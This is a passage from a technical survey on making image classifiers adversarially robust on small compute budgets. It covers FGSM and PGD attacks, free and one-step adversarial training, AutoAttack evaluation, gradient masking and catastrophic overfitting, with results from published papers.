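# Adversarial robustness on a small budget: image classifiers trained with little compute or little data

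## What robustness is, why it is expensive and how it is tested

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone alters the picture slightly to cause an error. Networks trained in the ordinary way have almost none. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a well-trained network give the wrong label. The altered pictures have been called adversarial examples ever since.

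In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a demonstration that many introductions still use. They shifted the input values of GoogLeNet, a network trained on photographs, up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the best-known result, a picture that still looks like a panda but that the network labels a gibbon. Several networks with different designs or training images often misclassify the same altered picture, so an attacker does not always need a copy of the target network.

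### The threat model and the two accuracies

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. In the usual threat model for image classifiers, the attacker knows the network's design, its weights and the details of any defence (a "white-box" setting), and succeeds by causing any wrong label. The only restriction is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset used most in this research, ε is usually 8/255 of the brightness range, so a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may become anything from 92 to 108. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, ε is usually 4/255.

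Robustness would be meaningless without such a limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey. Even changes of up to 8/255 can affect what people see in an image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate from a small human study that the original label no longer fits roughly a tenth of strongly attacked CIFAR-10 images.

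A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 had 95.01% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. A network of the same type, trained against attacks, had 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% robust accuracy.

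Results have improved since, though slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the public leaderboard *RobustBench* lists at the 8/255 budget. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of clean images right, so making a model robust usually also lowers its clean accuracy.

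Most of the work on cheap robustness uses four public collections of labelled pictures:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 64 × 64 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224 |

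For the two ImageNet collections, researchers use the official validation images as the test set. Older papers also report results on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, which is much easier than any of the four.

### From one gradient to an attack

Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For each batch of images, the computer runs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixel values, which an attacker can use to change the image in a way that raises the loss.

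Write $x$ for the picture, $y$ for its label, $\theta$ for the weights, $\delta$ for the attacker's change and $g$ for the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the pixel values. For small changes the loss is close to linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

The budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum on its own. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $\delta_i = +\epsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $\delta_i = -\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$. The worst change, and the rise in loss that it causes, are therefore

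$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \sum_i g_i\delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. For a toy picture with three values, a gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and a budget of 0.03, the attacker adds 0.03 to the first and third values and subtracts 0.03 from the second. The loss rises by 0.03 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.024.

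The sum also explains why such small changes do so much damage. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and FGSM shifts each one in the direction that raises the loss. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. If the gradient entries are all of similar size, a random pattern of +ε and −ε typically changes the loss in proportion to the square root of 3,072, about 55, while FGSM changes it in proportion to 3,072.

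Goodfellow and colleagues tested random noise as a defence. Their MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training on randomly perturbed digits left this error between 86% and 90%, whereas training on FGSM images cut it to 17.9%.

For a simple linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is exactly the worst attack. One that separated threes from sevens with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under it, at the large budget of 0.25 that MNIST allows. In a deep network the gradient changes on the way from $x$ to $x+\delta$, so one big step can miss errors that lie within the budget. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

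$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ clips every value back to within ε of the original picture. The attack also keeps the values inside the valid brightness range. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within ε of the original and, on CIFAR-10, take steps of 2/255. Extra steps make the attack stronger. The accuracy of their robust CIFAR-10 network fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

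They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be. The argument is persuasive for the networks they examined, but it assumes that the gradients are useful to the attack, and in many later defences they were not.

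### Training against the attack, and the bill

The defence that has held up best is to attack the network while training it. Mądry and colleagues put it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the allowed change to each picture that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all pictures after those changes. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no attack limited to such changes could succeed.

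Adversarial training alternates between the inner and outer problems, solving each approximately. For each batch, PGD runs for K steps against the current network, and the training program then makes one ordinary weight update on the attacked images. This update ignores how the attack would change with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this by showing that the gradient at the exact inner maximum points the right way for the outer problem. Real networks violate the theorem's assumptions, since they are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues instead point to their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

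Adversarial training can't reuse attacked images, because the weights change after every batch and each return to an image needs a new attack. Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass per batch, while adversarial training with a K-step attack needs K passes for the attack and one more for the update. Training with a ten-step attack therefore takes about eleven times as much compute.

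That is a count of passes, and other measures give somewhat different ratios. Bartoldson and colleagues count arithmetic operations and find that ten-step training takes nine times as many as ordinary training. An attack step can skip the part of the backward pass that computes gradients for the weights, which lowers the count. Shafahi and colleagues report training times on CIFAR-10 of 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for the seven-step version, a ratio of about seven, compared with the formula's eight. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed a smaller network, which took 6,954 seconds to train with a multi-step attack and 1,996 seconds with FGSM.

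These ratios determine which experiments a group with one graphics card can run. According to *Fast is better than free* (2020), ordinary training can produce a CIFAR-10 classifier in minutes and an ImageNet classifier in hours. Shafahi and colleagues note that two earlier groups used 53 and 128 data-centre GPUs for adversarial training on ImageNet.

Besides the extra compute for the attack steps, robustness needs a larger network than clean accuracy does. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also links robustness to higher compute, since a larger network needs more of it for every pass. Using more training data multiplies the compute further. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 300 million synthetic training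 images, six thousand times the size of the original training set.

The obvious way to save compute is to train with FGSM, a single-step attack (K = 1). This often fails because of catastrophic overfitting, which *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes as a drop to nearly zero in accuracy under multi-step attacks while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

### Why a robust accuracy is only an upper bound

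Testing with FGSM alone would not reveal that failure, and any other limited set of attacks can miss failures too. The goal is to measure the share of test images for which no allowed change causes an error, but a test measures only the share that withstood the attacks used. Every image that withstands all possible attacks also withstands those in the test, so the measured share can be higher than the true one but never lower. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the resulting asymmetry, in which one successful attack is enough to break a defence but its defender has to show that none exists.

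Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and occasionally a proof gives a lower bound. This lower bound, certified accuracy, is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no attack within a stated radius can succeed. For one MNIST network, certified accuracy is 93.32% and accuracy under the best attacks is 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between them. No such tight bounds are available for the standard robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so estimates of their robust accuracy depend on how good the attacks are.

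Gradient attacks most often fail because of gradient masking, which happens when a model's gradients no longer lead the attack to errors that still exist. An attacker who searches another way will find them. A crude example is a defence that rounds pixel values before the network receives them. Rounding is a step function, flat nearly everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero, PGD makes no progress, and the measured robust accuracy is misleadingly high.

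Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which defences cause this by design. Some contain an operation with no usable derivative, like the rounding. Others add randomness, so a single gradient is mostly noise. Still others run the picture through a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

They also found a way past each type. Against rounding, the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but treats it on the backward pass as if it left the picture unchanged, which is nearly true of most such filters. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Against long computations, the attacker uses a change of variables to avoid the troublesome part. Nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 claimed white-box robustness without proof, and seven of them relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven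 completely and the other in part. Apparent robustness is robust accuracy that disappears under a stronger or better-suited attack with the same budget.

Masking can also happen unintentionally. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes so small that it can round to exactly zero in finite computer arithmetic. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a strong gradient attack on cross-entropy, but 41.16% when the same attack used a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores.

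Their answer to such accidents is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune or mistune:

- An improved PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps. It starts with a step size of twice the budget, halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far.
- The same procedure on the scale-independent loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
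- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label and succeeds if that change fits the budget.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. It only queries the network's output scores, up to 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks matters because each fails badly against some defences. One CIFAR-10 defence replaced the network's activation functions with discontinuous ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a design meant to mask gradients. The defence's inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's test, FAB left accuracy at the clean level of 79.28%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

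AutoAttack was run on 49 published models and gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, where it came within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of the models and 30 points for eight. Models trained with multi-step adversarial training dropped only modestly. The public version of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, for example, fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. These results made AutoAttack the standard test, and *RobustBench* uses it to rank its entries.

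Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, because a fixed test can miss a defence's weakness by chance or, worse, people can design defences to pass it. Someone designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence after reading its paper and code. The designer may choose a different loss, attack the one component on which the defence depends, or use a search that doesn't need gradients.

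Tramèr and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all of the original papers had already included attacks that their authors considered adaptive, but often these had been built to break an earlier defence and were reused without much thought. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks. A checklist of warning signs can't replace these attacks either, since Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass the usual checks while its gradients are still masked.

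### Where the savings can come from

The compute needed for adversarial training is roughly the number of images, times the number of rounds through them, times K+1, times the compute for one pass through the network, where K is the number of attack steps. For CIFAR-10, with a hundred rounds and ten attack steps, that means 55 million single-image passes, compared with 5 million for ordinary training.

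Fast adversarial training reduces K, the number of gradient steps in the attack, to about one. Another approach keeps the full attack but trains on fewer images, chosen to represent the rest. A third does the heavy computation once, in advance, and stores the result in a specially built dataset, in the hope that ordinary training on it will yield a robust network. A group can also adapt a model that someone else has already trained. The proposals that need the least compute skip adversarial training and add some other protection to an ordinary network, and these have the longest record of apparent robustness.

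## Adversarial training at the price of ordinary training

By 2019, training against a single gradient step was an old idea with a bad reputation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had tried it on ImageNet with 50 machines, using an attack that took one step towards the label the network rated least likely. After training on a mix of clean and attacked images, the network kept about 74% accuracy under this attack, close to its 77.6% on clean images. An attack that took many small steps towards the least likely label cut accuracy to 7.5% at a perturbation limit of 4/255 and to 1.5% at 16/255. An ordinary network scored 5.5% and 0.7%, so the training gave almost no protection against the multi-step attack.

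One apparent cause is what Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. When they trained on FGSM images instead, the network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so a network can learn to infer the label from the change. Mądry and colleagues also saw label leaking, and their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD. They made an exception for small perturbation budgets, where the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds much the same images as PGD.

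*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a more general explanation. A flexible network can reach a low loss on FGSM images either by becoming robust to every allowed change or by learning during training to mask its gradients, changing them so that a single step along them no longer leads to a harmful image. The networks in the paper's experiments had learned to mask their gradients, since the images that FGSM produced against them were easy to classify even for undefended networks.

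### The free method

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to get the attack steps almost for nothing. For little extra work, one backward pass can deliver both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels. Standard adversarial training uses only one of the two each time: the K attack passes use the pixel gradient, and the final pass uses the weight gradient. The free method uses both every time:

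1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ, which is zero at the start of training.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the weight gradient $g_\theta$ and the pixel gradient $g_x$.
3. Update the weights and the perturbation together, where τ is the learning rate (how far the weights move per update):

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g_\theta, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_x),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big).$$

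4. Repeat this on the same batch until it has had m passes, then move to the next batch and keep δ as the starting point.

The replays let the attack build up over several steps, as in PGD, but each step targets a slightly different network because the weights have just changed. Replaying every batch m times would multiply the compute by m, so Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of rounds through the data by m. With m = 8, a schedule of 200 rounds becomes 25 rounds of eight passes each, and the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training.

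Training on the same batch m times in a row, called replay, could harm learning. To test this, ordinary networks were trained with replay and no attack. Their clean accuracy dropped a little for small m, and even at m = 16 it stayed above that of a network trained with seven-step PGD.

On CIFAR-10 the choice of m sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy, at almost constant cost:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD, 8/255) | Minutes |
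|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

On CIFAR-100, the free method with m = 8 reached 62.13% clean and 25.88% robust accuracy, compared with 59.87% and 22.76% for seven-step training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reproduced the CIFAR-10 result with m = 8 on a slightly different network, reporting 85.87% clean and 46.13% robust accuracy.

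Shafahi and colleagues say their method can be 7 to 30 times faster than other strong adversarial training. The lower figure comes from the CIFAR-10 timings. The upper one seems to come from counting passes, because an earlier ImageNet project had trained against a 30-step attack, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. The free method is only about three times faster than two-step training.

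The ImageNet run did the most to expand what a small group could attempt. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a common mid-sized network) in about two days on one workstation with four P100 cards, whereas earlier projects had used GPU clusters. They reported 40% accuracy against PGD with a perturbation limit of 2/255, which the abstract omits. The 40% came from training with m = 8. Training with m = 4 gave better results, with 64.4% clean and 43.4% robust accuracy. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 had 76.0% clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

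At the more usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, the free method's robust accuracy fell to 31.8%. Two-step PGD training reached 36.3%, with higher clean accuracy, but took 10,435 minutes compared with 3,016 for the free method. With a deeper network, ResNet-152, the free method came within half a point of two-step PGD's robust accuracy, but training took about 2.4 times as long, which eliminated most of the time saved.

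At about the same time, *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced YOPO, a different way to reuse gradients. The chain rule splits the pixel gradient into two factors. The first describes how the loss depends on the first layer's output, and computing it takes a pass through the whole network. The second describes how that output depends on the pixels, and it involves only the first layer. YOPO computes the first factor once, freezes it and takes several attack steps while recomputing only the second. With three steps per full pass, five full passes give 15 attack steps instead of five.

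Training a wide network with YOPO took 476 minutes, compared with 2,713 for ten-step PGD training and 667 for the free method. All three reached 47 to 48% robust accuracy. With one attack step per pass, YOPO is essentially the same as the free method, except that it updates the weights once per batch instead of after every pass.

Ordinary training took only 233 minutes in the same timings. The free method takes as long as ordinary training only when both make the same number of passes, and by 2019 people had learned to train ordinary networks with far fewer.

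### One step from a random start

Much of that progress came from DAWNBench, a competition to train networks as quickly and cheaply as possible. In *Fast is better than free*, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter applied its methods to adversarial training. They also noticed that networks trained with the free method resist PGD, while networks trained on plain FGSM do not, even though the free method uses only full-size FGSM steps.

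One difference is the starting point. Plain FGSM starts from the clean picture, and the free method starts from whatever perturbation the last batch left behind. That perturbation belongs to other images, so there is little reason to expect it to suit the new ones. Wong and colleagues guessed that any start other than zero would do, and replaced it with random noise. For each batch, their method draws a random value within the budget for every colour value, takes one FGSM step from there and clips the result:

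$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big).$$

It then makes an ordinary weight update on $x+\delta$. The step size α is 1.25ε, or 10/255 for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255. If the gradient for a colour value is positive, a perturbation that starts at −6/255 ends at +4/255, and one that starts at +3/255 would reach +13/255, so clipping reduces it to +8/255.

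They tried several starts and step sizes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points:

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Last batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
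| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* had already put a random start before an FGSM step, but it moved every pixel value up or down by exactly half the perturbation budget and then took a half-size step. When Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks this way with ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Their own version averaged 86%, with a standard deviation below one point.

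The speed came from two DAWNBench methods. A cyclic learning rate climbs steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, which lets a network finish training in tens of rounds instead of hundreds. Mixed precision does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and newer graphics cards have special circuits for this. With both, a CIFAR-10 network reached 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 in six minutes on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, while the free method had needed more than ten hours.

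Wong and colleagues used an exact verification method to prove the robustness of small MNIST networks trained with one step, because the history of one-step training raised the concern that such networks merely learn to mask their gradients. At a budget of 0.1, the method certified 96.8% of test images for the one-step network and 96.7% for one trained with PGD.

Proofs of that kind weren't feasible for the CIFAR-10 networks, but the networks later held up fairly well under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured accuracies of 43.21% for the random-start network, 41.47% for the free method and 44.83% for YOPO, each three to five points below the published figure. All three were within three points of Mądry's network, which used seven-step training. In 2026, Pan and Yao retrained networks with the two less compute-intensive methods, which still averaged between 43% and 45%.

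### How much the cheaper attack saved

The drop from ten hours to six minutes comes from several changes. Wong and colleagues also applied the faster training methods to PGD and to the free method and recorded how long each took to reach 45% robust accuracy, which makes it possible to separate the effects. Each replay counts as a round here, so 80 rounds of the free method with m = 8 go through the data only ten times.

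| Method | Rounds | Seconds per round | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free (m = 8), original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| Seven-step PGD, fast training | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free (m = 8), fast training | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| One step from a random start, fast training | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Fast training alone made seven-step PGD about 280 times faster. Replacing the seven steps with one made training another 2.8 times faster. Each round took a quarter of the time, as expected from using two passes instead of eight, but the one-step method needed 15 rounds while PGD needed ten. Fast training made the free method about 39 times faster, and switching to one random-start step again made training another 2.8 times faster.

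The schedule explains only part of the 280-fold reduction in training time. It cut the number of rounds from 205 to 10, a factor of about 20. The remaining factor of 14 comes from shorter rounds, due to mixed precision, a smaller network and different code. The older runs used a much wider network, and the timings don't show how much of the gain came from replacing it.

The 45% target also makes the one-step method look better than it is. Wong and colleagues conclude that it is as effective as PGD training, which is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. But in Wong and colleagues' own longer runs with the fast methods, seven-step PGD reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while one step from a random start reached 46.06% in 12. For a group that can spare about an hour on one graphics card, seven-step PGD with a modern schedule was arguably the better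 choice.

On ImageNet, the one-step method took 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, while the free method took 52. Mixed precision alone would have cut the free method's time to 39 hours. The one-step method was faster because it needed 15 rounds instead of 92 and used small versions of the images until the last three rounds. The attack itself saved no time, because it needs separate passes for the pixel gradient and the weight gradient, so each round takes twice as much computation as a round of the free method on images of the same size.

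Wong and colleagues also gave the free method the same shortcuts and amount of compute. It reached 27.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 30.2% for the one-step method and 31.1% for the full 52-hour free run. They caution that they had not tuned the shortcuts for the free method.

| ImageNet budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | One step, random start | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12 |
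| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52 |
| 4/255 | One step, random start | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12 |
| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52 |

The faster runs lost three to five points of clean accuracy, which the headline figures leave out. The attacker's budget matters even more when comparing those figures. The abstract of *Fast is better than free* gives 45% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet in the same sentence, although the ImageNet attacker could change each colour value by only 2/255, a quarter of the CIFAR-10 budget. Doubling that to 4/255, still only half of the CIFAR-10 budget, lowered the one-step network's score by 13 points. One-step training is also most likely to work at small budgets, as Mądry and colleagues had observed, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence that a single step is enough at larger ones.

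### What the random start changes

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by adding variety. Plain FGSM changes nearly every colour value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network trains only on the corners of the allowed region and can fit those alone. With a random start, many values land in between. This would also explain why the step of 16/255 failed, since it is twice the budget and pushes every value to the edge wherever it started.

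Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested and rejected this idea in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). They ran ten-step PGD training but moved every finished perturbation to a corner before the weight update. This should have reduced robustness if variety were essential, but robustness was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training.

Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation smaller. When α is between zero and 2ε, the root-mean-square change per colour value is

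$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}.$$

For ε = 8 and α = 10, in units of 1/255, the expression under the root is 50.5 and the result is about 7.1. Plain FGSM always gives 8. The formula also gives 8 for α = 16, so this account predicts that this step size fails too. Length matters because FGSM uses one gradient to approximate the loss as linear, and the error of that approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length.

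If that is right, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work as well as FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a step of 7/255 from the clean image and got 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start. Plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255 got 36.35%. They stopped training early in all three cases to keep the best network before any collapse.

This is strong evidence that randomness is not essential, though noise may still be useful in other forms. *Make Some Noise* (2022) treats noise as a way to vary the training images, separate from the attack, so it adds stronger noise and does not clip the result back to within ε of the clean image.

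A shorter step helps only at smaller perturbation budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, FGSM training worked at budgets up to 6/255 without a random start and up to 9/255 with one. At 10/255, robust accuracy fell to zero again because of catastrophic overfitting, Wong and colleagues' name for this sudden failure. The six-minute result used the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which is just inside the range where FGSM with a random start works.

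## How single-step training collapses, and the remedies

At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, single-step training from a random start works for some networks and not others. Teymourian and colleagues trained several networks this way, using the same settings and three runs for each. PreActResNet-18 reached 42.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. ResNet-18, which differs mainly in the order of operations within its layers, averaged 14.15%, and the spread across runs is consistent with only one of the three avoiding collapse. The much wider WideResNet-28 had 0.00% robust accuracy in every run. On CIFAR-100, even PreActResNet-18 fell to zero.

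### One collapse, batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a collapse in unusual detail while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Pan first tested the network once per epoch. Accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one test and the next. The network still resisted FGSM, the attack used in training, so the training log showed nothing wrong.

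Pan then repeated the run and saved the weights every 100 batches. Two neighbouring checkpoints bracket the collapse:

| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the single-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. After the collapse, the training attack moves images in directions unrelated to those that cause errors. Because the attack no longer causes errors, the network is in effect training on clean images, which would explain why its clean accuracy rises.

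Measured with more frequent checkpoints, the steep part of the fall lasted about 75 batches. The cosine began to decline earlier, dropping from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell.

A weak test would have missed this collapse. While ten-step PGD was breaking the network, robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD, using steps of 2/255, rose to 86%. This apparent robustness came from gradient masking, which ordinary training had produced unintentionally. More PGD steps don't always expose it fully. Two networks that collapsed in Pan's later experiments still scored about 25% under 50-step PGD, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack.

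Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that some failed much earlier than others. Of the images the network had classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median one. These images had smaller margins from the start, where the margin is the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

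### Bends in the loss

FGSM's linear approximation is exact only if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$A(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon).$$

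Gradient alignment is the average of $A$ over many images. In one FGSM run, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single round, while PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been almost as strong as the multi-step one.

Collapse and loss of linearity happen together, but something else could cause both. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got closer to a cause by studying a tiny network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters, that also collapsed. One filter had become an edge detector of a kind known to amplify fine-grained noise. Even slight noise then switched many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

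They could not find such filters in deep networks, and Pan's results suggest that none exist there. Pan took a collapsed ResNet-18 and restored the fifth or so of its parts that had changed most to their earlier values. PGD accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) attribute the collapse to training only with maximum-size perturbations. Their collapsed networks resisted full-size perturbations but failed against smaller ones in the same direction. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and measured it on a collapsed CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy under FGSM was 38.17% at a budget of 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.19% at 3/255.

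When single-step training has collapsed, the network's loss rises as the image moves away from the original, peaks, and falls again before the end of the attack step. The training attack jumps over this peak, so each weight update lowers the loss where the attack lands but leaves the peak in place for multi-step attacks to find.

Larger steps make collapse more likely. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports this effect in experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 grouped by the size of their gradients. The subsets with the largest gradients collapsed first.

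But a fixed step size can't be the whole cause, because ten-step PGD training stayed robust when Andriushchenko and Flammarion set every perturbation to full size. Full-size perturbations seem dangerous only when a single gradient determines their direction.

Whether training collapses also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. At 6/255, the random-start version collapsed after three rounds and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happens on CIFAR-10. They did not have the compute to repeat the ImageNet runs, so this reversal may have been due to chance.

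### Abnormal images and hidden triggers

In 2023 Runqi Lin, Chaojian Yu and Tongliang Liu drew attention to attacked images on which the attack backfires. An adversarial example is abnormal, in their terms, if the gradient step lowers the loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\eta+\delta, y) < L(\theta, x+\eta, y),$$

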